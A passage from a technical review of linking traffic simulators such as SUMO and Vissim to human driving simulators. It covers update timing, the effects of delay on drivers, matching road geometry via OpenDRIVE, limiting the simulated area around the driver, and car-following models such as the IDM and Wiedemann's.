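Politecnico di Milano avoided having to fill in vehicle positions between traffic updates by updating the traffic simulation more often than the screen. A server with a one-millisecond clock paces SUMO's 5-millisecond steps. This gives 200 traffic updates a second for a screen that shows 120 frames, so every frame has a fresh position. SUMO must finish each step within 5 milliseconds of real time, which it did on the team's computers with up to 60 vehicles in the network.

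| | Buffalo | FHWA | Milan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic simulator | Paramics | Vissim | SUMO |
| Traffic updates per second | 30 | 10 | 200 |
| Screen frames per second | 60 | More than 120 | 120 |
| Frames to estimate | Every other one | At least 11 in 12 | None |
| Distance covered between traffic updates at 30 m/s | 1 m | 3 m | 0.15 m |

The Milan paper reports a delay of 5 milliseconds, against 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in several earlier couplings. This is only the delay between the two simulators. The driver sees an event later, because the computers need time to draw each frame and a screen with 120 frames a second can add another 8 milliseconds before showing it. Beech, Stanton Fraser and Gilchrist (2026) mention in *Visuomotor adaptation and savings to constant and varying visual feedback delays* that they once filmed a standard laptop in slow motion and found a delay of about 90 milliseconds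 between the movement of the mouse and the cursor. If the Milan displays were similarly slow, most of the delay would lie outside the link between the simulators.

### Lockstep

The Milan system relies on SUMO finishing in time. When some simulators take longer than others, engineers often run them in lockstep, so that every simulator completes the current step before any of them starts the next. This keeps each car's position consistent across the simulators.

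MOSAIC, an open-source program that coordinates simulators, waits for every simulator it connects. FHWA uses it to join CARLA, SUMO and a communication simulator, and notes that this waiting makes real-time operation difficult to guarantee. The waiting matters only when a person is driving.

A clock can keep a lockstep simulation from running too fast, and the agency suggests 60 ticks a second, but there is no comparable fix for a simulation that runs too slowly.

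Suppose each step of the traffic simulation covers 0.1 seconds but takes 0.12 seconds to calculate. The traffic then moves at five-sixths of real-time speed, so a leading car travelling at 30 m/s in the traffic simulator appears to the participant to travel at 25 m/s. If the participant's own car still runs in real time at 30 m/s, it gains 5 metres on the leader every second. The participant will have to slow down, even though the data show the leader holding a constant speed.

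In *Proof-of-Concept einer komplexen Co-Simulationsumgebung*, Henning, Buse and colleagues at Paderborn University measured how close to this limit a lockstep simulation can run. They coupled SUMO with a vehicle model for the driver's car, the game engine Unity3D for the display, and Veins, which simulates radio messages between vehicles. They allowed 100 milliseconds for each step. SUMO needed 8 to 15 milliseconds and the display about 17. The vehicle model ran in much shorter steps, which took one millisecond each. Veins was by far the slowest.

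To give Veins as much time as possible, the interface software keeps SUMO one step ahead and stores the result. At each tick, the interface sends the stored positions immediately, and SUMO computes the next step while Veins processes the radio messages.

The researchers first replaced the radio calculation with a program that only waited. The simulation stayed in real time when the wait was at most 95 milliseconds per step. Waits of random length also worked if they averaged no more than 95 milliseconds, because the quicker steps that followed a late one made up the lost time. A test driver then drove around a virtual neighbourhood of Paderborn among 5 to 25 other vehicles, each broadcasting ten messages a second. The simulation stayed in real time with up to 20 vehicles.

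Each added vehicle both sends messages and receives those of the others, so the number of messages to process grows faster than the number of vehicles. If all vehicles are within range of each other, one round of broadcasts produces 380 messages to process with 20 vehicles and 600 with 25.

*Interactive Driving Simulator for Car2X Scenarios* (Franke, 2018), a bachelor's thesis by a co-author of that paper, describes what the driver of the same system sees when the simulation often misses its deadlines. The surrounding cars slow down or jump, but the driver's own car does not, because the vehicle model sends its position directly to the display. Franke drove 126 km of test laps himself and found that two or three missed deadlines went unnoticed. This is weak evidence, because he had built the system and was its only test driver.

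Storing SUMO's results delays the traffic's reactions to the driver. When the driver brakes, SUMO receives the car's new position at the next tick, up to 0.1 seconds later. If the interface moves the car in the usual way, the other vehicles can respond only in the following step, and the interface then holds that result for one more tick. The first reaction would appear on the screen 0.2 to 0.3 seconds after the driver brakes. This delay adds to the reaction time already allowed for in SUMO's car-following formula, and a participant would probably attribute it to a slow driver behind them.

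### Free-running clocks

Alternatively, each simulator can run by its own computer's clock and use the data it last received from the others. No simulator waits for another, so one slow program cannot delay the driving simulator.

FHWA's distributed testing framework connects simulators, real vehicles and equipment at different sites. It leaves out MOSAIC for speed. The computers have no shared source of time, and their clocks may not agree. This lets the whole system run in near real time, but FHWA notes that problems can arise if one participant lags far behind, because the simulators may then represent the world in different states.

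Such a disagreement can determine who goes first at a merge. Suppose two people at different sites approach the same merge side by side at 30 m/s, and each receives the other's position 0.1 seconds late. Each sees the other car 3 metres behind their own, so both may conclude that they should go first. If they collide, it will be hard to say whether either driver made a mistake, because each was ahead on their own screen.

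Better clock synchronisation reduces the error but does not remove network delay. FHWA mentions another driving simulator that uses a standard internet protocol for setting clocks to keep its components within a sixtieth of a second of each other. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s covers half a metre in that time.

FHWA plans to add cooperative automated vehicles to its simulator. For that version it prefers central timing if the computers are fast enough, and separate clocks otherwise. This order seems right because a researcher can tell from the log that a lockstep simulation ran late, but may not be able to tell which record is wrong when the records of two separately clocked simulators conflict, since each may look plausible.

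### How delay affects the driver

Most experiments on delay have slowed the response of the participant's own car. Many come from research on remote driving, where video and commands have to travel over a mobile network.

A delay of 150 milliseconds seems to do little harm in ordinary driving. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, had 29 students drive through a simulated city in CARLA, with pedestrians, traffic lights and slow cars to overtake. The car responded to the controls after either 50 or 150 milliseconds. The longer delay made no significant difference to completion times, braking, steering or mental workload. There were no crashes at 50 milliseconds and three at 150, too few to tell whether the longer delay made crashes more likely.

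Longer delays are clearly harmful. Musicant and colleagues cite their group's earlier experiment on simulated highways, in which performance was maintained at a delay of 150 milliseconds but became significantly worse at 250. They also describe a study by Brudnak in which a half-second delay made drivers go 30% slower and more than doubled their deviation from the path.

The students also tried a display that extrapolated the position of their own car at constant speed and drew it 150 milliseconds ahead, but it brought no measurable benefit. In one left turn across traffic, the hardest braking was more than twice as strong with the display as in the 50-millisecond condition. The researchers suggest this was because the prediction vanished whenever the car stopped and reappeared in front of it when it moved off. Extrapolating other cars is a different task, but here too a correct formula produced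 a picture that may have confused the driver.

People can also get used to a delay. Beech and colleagues asked 40 people to keep a car in the middle of a winding road while the steering responded late. The delay was a constant 230 milliseconds for half of them, and for the others it changed every 0.4 seconds to a random value between 130 and 330 milliseconds. The software held the speed at about 30 mph, so they could not make the task easier by slowing down. Their steering errors shrank over the 20 delayed drives in each session and from one weekly session to the next. When the delay ended, the average error was 0.21 metres larger than before it began, because the participants continued for a while to steer the way they had learned to with the delay.

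A practice drive will help participants in simulator studies cope with a constant delay. However, good steering afterwards doesn't show that the delay was harmless, because participants may have learned habits that they would not use on a road.

The varying delay was no worse than the constant one, which surprised the researchers because earlier experiments had found the opposite. In one of them, people drove better with a constant delay of 358 milliseconds than with a varying one that averaged just under 100. Beech and colleagues suspect that the pattern of variation matters, because their own delays were spread evenly over a fixed range, while some of the earlier ones included occasional very long delays. If they are right, a simulation that is usually on time but occasionally very late could be worse than one that is always slightly late.

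In a coupled simulation, the surrounding traffic is typically delayed while the driver's own car is not, but none of these experiments tested that case. The steering results are most relevant to the fast loop between the driver and the car, and suggest keeping its total delay, including the display, below about 150 milliseconds. The evidence on delayed traffic consists mainly of the Buffalo participants' dislike of flutter and Franke's impressions. The effect on following distance follows from simple geometry, but none of these studies measured whether a 3-metre difference changed how people drove.

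There is even less evidence on simulator sickness, the nausea and dizziness that some people feel in a simulator. *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (2018) describes a study of helicopter pilots by Jennings and colleagues, in which longer delays made sickness more frequent and more intense. It also describes an experiment by Blissing and colleagues, in which people drove real cars through a slalom while watching delayed video in a headset. The drivers adapted, but the researchers did not assess sickness, and the runs were too short to expect any. A delay in a headset shifts the whole scene each time the wearer turns their head, whereas late traffic on a fixed screen affects only a few cars. The pilots' results therefore probably overstate the risk from late traffic.

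Sickness can also have causes unrelated to late data. *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators* (2025) attributes it to the mismatch between full-scale images and the scaled-down movements of the platform. The researchers compared four motion settings with people who sat in the simulator without driving, and sickness was lowest when the platform did not move. If participants feel ill, a team should probably check the platform's motion before shortening SUMO's time step.

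### Short steps or more vehicles

Every traffic update takes computing time, so a simulation with shorter steps can handle fewer vehicles in real time. The Milan team chose short steps and accepted a limit of 60 vehicles. They note that longer steps allow larger networks but increase position delays. If the computing time per step rose in proportion to the number of vehicles, the same computers could, very roughly, handle 1,200 vehicles with steps of 0.1 seconds.

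Whether this is worthwhile depends on the study. Sixty vehicles are enough for a single roundabout, where drivers judge short gaps at close range, but too few for a motorway at rush hour. For the motorway, steps of 0.1 seconds with extrapolation seem better, since cars on a straight road will be within a few centimetres of their correct positions. The traffic will still react up to a step or two late.

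Fetching the vehicles' positions may take longer than moving them. In the Bologna test described earlier, fetching every position raised the average time per step from 1.6 milliseconds to 18, far more than Milan's 5. Drawing the vehicles also takes time. In Paderborn, the frame rate fell steadily as Franke added vehicles, to an average of 36 frames a second with 200. Both fetching and drawing times depend on how many vehicles the interface passes to the driving simulator, and the driver can see only a small fraction of the network at any time.

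## Building the same road in both simulators and limiting the simulated area

Before the interface software can pass vehicles between the two simulators, engineers have to build the same road in both. The traffic simulator needs only a network that gives each lane's centre line, width and speed limit, and which lanes it leads to. The driving simulator needs a 3D scene with a road surface, kerbs, painted lines and roadside objects. The traffic simulator places each car in the middle of the lane in its network, and the driving simulator draws the car at those coordinates, even if the lane is somewhere else in the 3D scene.

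Drivers will probably notice a one-metre error in lane position. A car 1.8 metres wide has 85 cm to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so if the scene's lanes lie a metre to the left of the network's, every surrounding car drives with its right wheels over the line. Cars drive over the kerb at a corner if the network's path is tighter than the one painted in the scene. Errors in height look even stranger. A 2% slope changes the road's height by 2 metres over 100 metres, so cars from a flat network would sink into the road on the way up and float above it on the way down.

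The driving simulator can correct height errors by placing each car on the simulator's own road surface. Sideways errors are harder to correct, because the software can't easily distinguish a misplaced road from a car that really is near the edge of its lane. Because of these errors, the traffic simulator may also assign the participant's car to the wrong lane, even though the participant is driving in the middle of the correct one.

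### From maps and drawings to two matching roads

Hou and colleagues at Buffalo started from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. They warn that such public road data are usually imprecise and prone to change, so they corrected the network by hand against Google's satellite images. They call this labour-intensive, and the route in their main experiment was only 2.5 miles long, with ten signalised junctions. Satellite images show lanes and markings well but not height, so the method suits flat streets best.

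The researchers in Milan started with a SUMO network of a three-arm roundabout. They exported it to RoadRunner, MathWorks' editor for 3D road scenes, translated the result with the Unreal game engine and loaded it into VI-WorldSim, the program that draws the driver's view. According to *SUMO Roundabout Simulation with Human in the Loop*, this procedure guarantees that the two road networks correspond.

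The guarantee does not cover the smoother paths that the software shifts SUMO's cars onto. The team had to model a smoother path for each path in the SUMO network, which is much easier for one roundabout than for a city. Varela's (2023) Milan thesis, which bases its traffic on real conditions, lists aligning the two scenarios among its main objectives, which suggests that the task still took some effort.

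The Braunschweig team wanted an automatic converter between SILAB and SUMO, but the two programs describe roads very differently. SILAB builds roads from modules and can choose the next module while the participant drives, so repeating a single junction module could create an endless grid of city streets. Barthauer and Hafner had to rule this feature out because it can put different modules in the same place at different times, while SUMO uses one fixed network for the whole run.

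Junctions were harder to convert. In SUMO, a junction is an object with a border and internal lanes that connect each entrance to each exit. SILAB has no such object, so the converter must work out where each junction begins. SUMO also places every stop line at the end of a lane, while SILAB allows one anywhere along the lane. A conversion that ignored this difference would make cars stop well short of the painted line or beyond it.

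Barthauer and Hafner considered two ways to build the same road in both simulators. An engineer could draw the road in SILAB's editor over a background image, convert it to a SUMO network and check the result against the same image. Or separate tools could generate both networks from a common source, such as laser scans of a real road. In 2018 their converter handled only stretches of road without junctions, and support for traffic lights was also unfinished. For a test at a single crossroads, they drew the network twice, once in each program's editor.

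### OpenDRIVE

A common file format can save engineers from writing a new converter for every pair of simulators. The best established format is OpenDRIVE, which the industry association ASAM publishes for free. ASAM (2026) released the current version, 1.9.0, in May.

Each road in an OpenDRIVE file follows a reference line made of straight lines, arcs, spirals and cubic curves. The file gives the position of everything else by its distance along this line and its distance to the side. Lanes have widths that can vary along the road, and an elevation profile gives the height. The spirals join straight stretches to bends. Along a spiral of length L, the curvature κ (one divided by the radius) changes steadily with the distance s:

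κ(s) = κ₀ + (κ₁ − κ₀)s/L

If a straight road leads into a bend with a radius of 500 metres through a 100-metre spiral, the radius halfway along the spiral is 1,000 metres. A driver can therefore turn the steering wheel gradually. The file contains a separate "connecting road" for each path through a junction.

An OpenDRIVE file can also contain road markings, signs and traffic lights. It does not include moving traffic, as ASAM notes, or the full shapes of buildings and trees, which need other formats. Traffic simulators simplify the road when they import the file. The table compares the import rules in SUMO's documentation with those in PTV Group's *OpenDRIVE-elements and OpenDRIVE-beads*, a page of the Vissim manual.

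| In the OpenDRIVE file | After import into SUMO | After import into Vissim |
|---|---|---|
| Arcs and spirals | Short straight segments, with a precision the user can set | Links with intermediate points at least 0.5 m apart |
| Gradual change in width | Constant width within each lane | Constant width if the change is under 0.25 m, otherwise a connecting piece of interpolated width |
| Connecting roads | Paths through a junction whose outline SUMO generates | Connectors between links |
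| Traffic lights | Car signals only, by default one set of lights per junction | An invented 90-second cycle, with green time shared equally |
| Pavements and hard shoulders | Left out by default | Pavements kept, shoulders left out |

The loss of curvature matters most at junctions. If a segment of length c replaces part of an arc of radius R, the largest gap between them is about

h = c²/8R

and the direction changes by about c/R radians from one segment to the next. With 20-metre segments on a motorway bend of radius 1,000 metres, the gap is 5 cm and the change of direction about one degree, which hardly anyone would notice. With 4-metre segments on a 10-metre turn at a junction, the gap is 20 cm and the car's heading jumps by 23 degrees. A SUMO user who steered an automated car along such paths found the segments "quite noticeable", as Ruud, in *Junction cornering granularity*, reported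 to the mailing list. Segments of one metre would reduce the jump to about 6 degrees, and the driving simulator could smooth the rest.

Changes in lane width cause a different kind of error. Mirko explains in *OpenDrive conversions to .net.xml* that SUMO's importer tries to follow the reference line but has to keep each lane's width constant. Where a slip road tapers from 3.5 metres to nothing, the driver sees the painted lines converge, but the lane in SUMO cannot narrow with them. According to *Guidance on Exporting as OpenDRIVE (.xodr)* (2025), the only way to change the width in SUMO's network editor is to split the road into pieces. Participants watch the cars alongside most closely when merging, so merges are worth checking by eye before an experiment.

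Vissim imports the road's heights but not its lane markings or lane-change rules. Unless an engineer re-enters the rules by hand, surrounding cars may change lanes across a solid line that the participant can see. Participants are less likely to notice the invented signal cycle, since the driving simulator can show the same lights as Vissim, but the queues will be wrong if the real lights have different timings. PTV Group warns that files in version 1.5.0 or later may contain elements that cause import errors.

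SUMO can both read and write OpenDRIVE files, but starting from a detailed OpenDRIVE file seems better because the driving simulator can use the original curves and the traffic simulator a simplified copy. If the scene starts from SUMO's straight segments, someone has to put the curves back. An import option also stores each lane's original name in the SUMO network, which helps the interface software refer to the same lane in both programs.

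### Limiting the exchange to nearby vehicles

Once the roads match, engineers can reduce the data exchanged by including only vehicles near the participant. In Buffalo, Paramics simulates the whole network, but the interface exchanges vehicles and traffic light states only within 200 metres of the subject vehicle. To save more time, frequent checks, such as whether an object is in sight, use the larger of the east–west and north–south distances. Applied to a 200-metre limit, this method covers a square whose corners are 283 metres from the vehicle.

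A motorway example shows how the radius affects both the amount of data and the driver's view. Suppose there are three lanes in each direction, with 20 vehicles per kilometre in every lane. A circle of radius R around the driver covers a stretch of length 2R, so the number of vehicles to exchange is

N = 2R × 20 × 6

with R in kilometres. For 200 metres this gives 48 vehicles, including the participant's own. A 10-kilometre motorway would contain 1,200, so the interface passes on only 4% of them.

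Suppose the participant drives at 30 m/s and a faster car approaches from behind at 35 m/s. It gains 5 metres every second, so if it appears in the mirror 200 metres back, it takes 40 seconds to draw level. The participant has much less time to react to a stationary queue ahead, because they approach it at 30 m/s.

| Radius | Vehicles to exchange | Time the faster car is visible before it draws level | Time from first sight of a stationary queue to reaching it |
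|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 48 | 40 s | 7 s |
| 500 m | 120 | 100 s | 17 s |
| 1,000 m | 240 | 200 s | 33 s |

Simulating traffic only 200 metres ahead of the driver is not enough, although forty seconds in the mirror is plenty. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², needs 210 metres to stop from 30 m/s. A queue would therefore appear too late for gentle braking, and researchers might record the harder braking as the participant's normal behaviour.

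Hou and colleagues state that the 200-metre limit did not reduce visual fidelity. That is plausible on their city route, where a car at 35 mph takes 13 seconds to cover the distance and other traffic often blocks the view. On a motorway, an area that extends much further ahead of the car than behind it would work better than a circle for the same amount of data.

### Two circles around the driver

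The link between Aimsun and SCANeR also changes which program moves the surrounding cars. *An integrated framework combining a traffic simulator and a driving simulator* (That and Casas Vilaró, 2011) describes SCANeR as handling the driver's immediate surroundings and Aimsun as handling the whole road network.

The user sets two concentric circles in SCANeR. According to Aimsun's *SCANeR Connector* manual page, SCANeR controls the position, speed and behaviour of vehicles inside the inner circle, and Aimsun controls them everywhere else. Aimsun sends SCANeR data on every vehicle that enters the ring between the circles. The road comes from a RoadXML file, and the manual tells users not to modify anything they import, because the geometry must match exactly in both programs.

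The ring gives SCANeR some time to prepare before it has to take over a car. With radii of 200 and 300 metres, the faster car in the motorway example would spend 20 seconds in the ring, but an oncoming car at 30 m/s would cross it in under two seconds.

This arrangement lets SCANeR move the nearby cars at its own update rate, which avoids much of the delay between simulators. However, the cars near the participant follow SCANeR's rules, even if the researchers have carefully calibrated Aimsun's. Aimsun still determines how many cars arrive and when, but not how they respond when the participant cuts in. A car may also brake or speed up for no visible reason at the inner circle if the two programs use different following distances.

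### Olstam's moving window

A third approach simulates traffic only within a certain distance of the driver. Johan Olstam developed it at VTI, the Swedish road and transport research institute, using a simulated window that moves with the subject vehicle. Maroto, Delso and colleagues (2006) used a similar moving "control zone" for city traffic.

The window has to reach well beyond what the driver can see. If it is too short and the driver keeps changing speed, the road ahead or behind may empty before new vehicles arrive. Simulating a long window in detail takes computing time, so Janson Olstam (2003), in *Traffic Generation for the VTI Driving Simulator*, divided it into three parts. The middle part is the "simulated area", where vehicles follow one another and change lanes according to full driver models. The program updates these vehicles about ten times a second, and updates those within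 the driver's sight at least 50 times a second.

There is one "candidate area" ahead and another behind. Vehicles in these areas drive at their desired speed and pass one another as if each had its own lane, so updating them once a second is enough. In tests with about 3,500 vehicles an hour and a window of 40 to 50 km, a simulation step averaged less than a millisecond on a 2 GHz computer.

In the 2003 version, vehicles cross into the simulated area of a motorway as follows:

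- At the back edge, a faster vehicle may enter any lane that has enough space. If there is none, the program holds the vehicle at the edge and tries again at the next step. The edge moves with the participant, so the vehicle in effect slows to the participant's speed.
- At the front edge, the area catches up with slower vehicles. They may enter only the right lane, because in the left lane they would block faster vehicles on their way out.

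Vehicles that leave the simulated area become candidates again, and the program deletes them when they reach the outer end of the window. It also creates new vehicles there. The program creates only vehicles faster than the participant at the rear, because slower ones would not catch up, and only slower vehicles at the front.

Simply creating fast cars at the normal intervals would produce too many of them. The program therefore draws vehicles at random, each with a speed and a time gap, until it gets one faster than the participant. It discards the slower ones but keeps the space they would have taken up. The fast car's arrival time is

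T = (v₁t₁ + v₂t₂ + … + vₙtₙ)/(vₙ − v)

where v₁ to vₙ are the speeds of the vehicles drawn, t₁ to tₙ their time gaps and v the participant's speed. Suppose the participant drives at 30 m/s and the program draws cars at 28, 29 and 35 m/s, with gaps of 2, 3 and 2 seconds. They take up 56, 87 and 70 metres, or 213 in all, and the third car arrives after 213/5, or about 43 seconds. Without the space for the two slower cars it would arrive after 14 seconds, and the participant would meet three times as many fast drivers.

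The 2003 program covered only straight, level motorways without slip roads, and Olstam had tested it only with software that imitated the driving simulator. *A framework for simulation of surrounding vehicles in driving simulators* (Olstam, Lundgren and colleagues, 2008) describes a later version that also handled rural roads with overtaking and had run in VTI's own simulator. The later version simulated the outer areas with a mesoscopic model, which is less detailed than a microscopic one and takes less time to compute.

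Olstam and colleagues verified that the program reached the intended traffic flow and that the outer areas saved computing time. For validation, they counted how often other vehicles caught up with the subject vehicle (passive catch-ups) and how often it caught up with them (active catch-ups). Agreement was good for both kinds on rural roads and for passive catch-ups on motorways. It was weaker for active catch-ups on motorways, which they attributed to the lane-changing model.

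These counts are a sensible test of the zones, since a fault at the edges would produce too many or too few encounters. They provide little information about what happens in an encounter, and Hou and colleagues note that the study included no detailed validation of individual driver behaviour. Participants in an earlier experiment judged whether the simulated vehicles behaved realistically. Janson Olstam (2005) reports in *A model for simulation and generation of surrounding vehicles in driving simulators* that the results were promising but left room for improvement.

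The moving window is a poor choice for studying how one driver affects the traffic. If a participant merges at 25 m/s and makes the cars behind brake, the slowdown typically travels backwards at about 4 m/s, so the two move apart at 29 m/s. When the simulated area extends one kilometre to the rear, the slowdown reaches its edge after about 35 seconds and vanishes, because candidate vehicles never hold one another up. Researchers who want to measure the resulting queue need to simulate the whole road and limit only the exchange, as the Buffalo team did.

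## How the surrounding traffic is generated

The amount of traffic around a participant can change an experiment's results. In Janson Olstam's example, a driver's ability to use a phone depends on how busy the road is. Engineers therefore start by deciding how many vehicles enter the network and where they go.

### From traffic counts to moving vehicles

An origin–destination table describes travel demand as the number of trips from each place where vehicles enter the network to each place where they leave it. Roadside detectors only count the vehicles that pass them, so many different tables can fit the same counts.

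Suppose 400 cars an hour join a motorway at one junction and 400 leave at the next, with an extra lane connecting the two. If they are the same 400 cars, none of them has to change lanes. If they are all different cars, 800 an hour have to cross between the extra lane and the main road, so a participant merging there would face much harder traffic even though the counts are the same.

In *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated traffic from radar counts at three signalised junctions in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. They used SUMO's routeSampler tool to search for a set of whole trips that reproduced the counts. Following federal guidelines, they chose one representative day from a two-month period, simulated it from 5:30 a.m. to noon, and checked the simulated volumes against the limits in the same guidelines. A real day seems a better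 basis than an average, because averaging congested and quiet days may produce a traffic pattern that never occurs.

Signal timings matter because red lights bunch cars together, so a participant further along the road meets a group of cars and then a gap. If the timings are unknown, researchers have to infer them. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) uses recordings from Waymo's automated cars, whose sensors capture only the lights for the car's own approach. Liang estimated the states of the other lights from the movement of traffic. For example, a vehicle that approaches the stop line at speed without slowing probably has a green light.

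The simulated roads start empty, so the Buffalo team ran Paramics alone before each drive. On a 10-kilometre motorway, the first car, travelling at 25 m/s, needs almost seven minutes to reach the far end, and queues can take longer to form. Klischat and colleagues also used SUMO to control the subject vehicle during this initial period, so the test can begin just before an interesting situation.

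### The Intelligent Driver Model

Once a vehicle is on the road, a car-following model controls its speed. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a good one to study in detail because it is short and each of its parameters has a clear meaning. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it for single-lane traffic. The acceleration is

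dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

and the desired gap s\* is

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the following car | 30 m/s |
| v₀ | Its desired speed on an empty road | 33.3 m/s |
| Δv | Its speed minus the speed of the car ahead | 0 or 3 m/s |
| s | Actual gap, bumper to bumper | 30 m |
| s₀ | Minimum gap, kept even at a standstill | 2 m |
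| T | Desired time gap to the car ahead | 1.5 s |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking rate | 1.5 m/s² |
| δ | Exponent that sets how late acceleration fades as the car nears v₀ | 4 |

On an empty road, the last term in the brackets disappears. The car pulls away with acceleration a, which falls to zero as its speed reaches v₀. In traffic, the car brakes harder the further the actual gap falls below the desired gap.

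The term with Δv increases the desired gap when the car is catching up with the one ahead. *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, a textbook chapter, explains its effect with a car approaching a stationary obstacle. To stop in time, the car must brake at a rate of at least r = v²/2s. The term makes it brake at r²/b, where b is the comfortable braking rate. If b is 1.5 m/s², a car that needs 1 m/s² brakes at only 0.67 m/s², so the required rate rises as it gets closer. A car that needs 3 m/s² brakes at 6 m/s², so the required rate falls. In both cases the braking tends towards the comfortable rate.

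### A car cuts in

Suppose a car follows another on a motorway at 30 m/s, and a participant merges 30 metres in front of it. If the participant is also driving at 30 m/s, the follower's desired gap is 2 + 45 = 47 metres, and its acceleration is

1 − 0.66 − (47/30)² = −2.1 m/s²

This is firm braking, but not alarming. If the participant is 3 m/s slower, the term with Δv adds 37 metres to the desired gap, which becomes 84 metres:

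1 − 0.66 − (84/30)² = −7.5 m/s²

The follower brakes as hard as it would in an emergency. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) takes 8 m/s² as the physical limit of braking. Yet at a speed difference (Δv) of 3 m/s, the follower would need ten seconds to close the 30-metre gap (s). Braking at a constant Δv²/2s, or 0.15 m/s², would be enough to avoid contact, and a real driver could do that by easing off the accelerator.

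The formula's braking rate falls below 3 m/s² within about half a second, so the car behind would appear in the mirror to brake sharply and briefly. The participant may conclude that the merge was dangerous and wait for a larger gap next time, and the researchers would then record caution caused by the traffic model.

Kesting and colleagues explain that the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) brakes early enough to prevent a crash even if the car ahead suddenly brakes to a standstill. Human drivers assume the driver ahead won't brake that hard without a reason, so they regard a small gap between cars at similar speeds as only mildly critical.

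Two revisions of the IDM address its flaws. The Improved IDM corrects the gaps between cars driving close to their desired speed. Under the original formula, the follower in the example would settle 80 metres behind a car travelling at 30 m/s, although its desired gap is 47 metres. The revision reduces the gap to 47 metres but hardly changes how the follower reacts when a slower car cuts in.

The second revision is the ACC model, which Kesting and colleagues developed for adaptive cruise control. It uses a "constant-acceleration heuristic", the highest acceleration that avoids a crash if both cars keep their current accelerations. When the car ahead is slower and holds a constant speed, this is

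a_CAH = −Δv²/2s

If the IDM brakes harder than this, the new acceleration is

a_ACC = (1 − c)a_IDM + c[a_CAH + b tanh((a_IDM − a_CAH)/b)]

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the part in square brackets can exceed the braking that the heuristic requires by at most b. The "coolness factor" c is usually 0.99, which keeps 1% of the IDM's reaction to prevent reckless driving at very small gaps. The table shows the example's braking rates in m/s².

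| | Equal speeds | Closing at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to avoid contact | 0 | 0.15 |
| IDM | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Improved IDM | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| ACC model | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The ACC model still brakes hard in an emergency. Kesting and colleagues simulated a car cutting in 10 metres ahead of a follower travelling 30 km/h faster. Both the IDM and the ACC model started braking at close to 8 m/s², and the smallest gap was 5.5 metres with the IDM and 4 metres with the ACC model. When the car cut in at the same distance but both cars were travelling at the same speed, the ACC model stayed within its comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s², while the IDM again reached 8 m/s².

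The ACC version is therefore the better choice when a person drives in IDM traffic, at least where people merge. It still imitates a human driver imperfectly, since neither version includes a reaction time. SUMO's default model, essentially Gipps' model with random variation, has a different weakness. According to the textbook chapter, a car in the simplified Gipps model can only accelerate at one fixed rate, brake at another or hold its speed, and the result is "robotic".

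### Wiedemann's model in Vissim

Vissim's model describes what drivers notice. Rainer Wiedemann published it in Karlsruhe in 1974, and PTV Group's *Driving states in the traffic flow model according to Wiedemann* lists four states:

- Free driving. No car ahead affects the driver, whose speed varies slightly around the desired speed.
- Approaching. The driver slows down to match a slower car by the time the gap shrinks to the desired safety distance.
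- Following. The driver keeps roughly the same distance without consciously braking or accelerating.
- Braking. The gap has fallen below the safety distance, for example because another car has squeezed in, and the driver brakes moderately or hard.

Drivers change state at thresholds that depend on distance and speed difference. Stebens (1995), in *Traffic Simulation with the Wiedemann Model*, explains the perception threshold by the angle the car ahead takes up in the driver's view. As the gap x shrinks, this angle grows at about wΔv/x², where w is the car's width and Δv is the speed difference. At three times the distance, the same speed difference makes the angle grow only a ninth as fast, so the driver notices it much later.

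Vissim's simulated drivers also misjudge the speed of the car ahead. According to PTV Group's *Operating principles of the car following model*, they slow to slightly below its speed, notice that they are falling back and gently speed up again. A participant who watches a Vissim car in the mirror will therefore see it drift closer and further away, which looks more human than a constant gap. By default, the simulated drivers also take account of four vehicles ahead and of those in the adjacent lanes.

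Vissim has two versions of the model. The later one, Wiedemann 99, is mainly for motorways and has ten parameters. *Leader-Follower Identification with Vehicle-Following Calibration for Non-Lane-Based Traffic* (2024) gives default values of 0.9 seconds for the time gap and 4 metres for the range within which the following distance drifts. With a standstill distance of 1.5 metres, a simulated driver at 30 m/s follows at 28.5 to 32.5 metres. If a participant cut in 30 metres ahead at the same speed, the simulated driver would hardly react.

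Most of the difference from the IDM comes from the time gap. An IDM driver with a time gap of 0.9 seconds would brake at only 0.6 m/s² in the same situation. Two studies may therefore have similar traffic even if they use different models, and different traffic if they use the same model with different settings.

### Giving way and changing lanes

Traffic simulators use gap acceptance to determine when a vehicle may cross another's path, which car-following models do not cover. A vehicle goes if the gap in the other stream of traffic is long enough. If a driver on a side road needs five seconds to turn, a car approaching at 14 m/s (50 km/h) has to be at least 70 metres away. A fixed minimum gap makes simulated drivers too consistent, because real drivers often accept shorter gaps after a long wait.

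*Clustering Strategies of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019) describes two kinds of lane change in Vissim: necessary changes, which keep the vehicle on its route, and free changes, which move it into a better lane. Whether a gap in the new lane is suitable depends on the vehicle's own speed and on how fast the vehicle behind it in that lane is approaching.

As Erdmann describes, SUMO checks at every simulation step whether a vehicle has a reason to change lanes. The reasons, in order of priority, are to follow its route, to make room for other vehicles, to drive faster and to obey the rule to keep to one side. Because the route comes first, a car may leave a fast lane long before its exit.

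These rules leave out most of the negotiation between drivers. In a real merge, one driver edges over to see whether the other will yield. Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues at the University of Leeds built a traffic simulator to model this negotiation, intended for use with driving simulators. It treats a motorway merge as a game in which each driver's best choice depends on the other's. One of the test scenarios copied the layout of the I-80 motorway, for which real traffic data exist.

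### What looks wrong from the driver's seat

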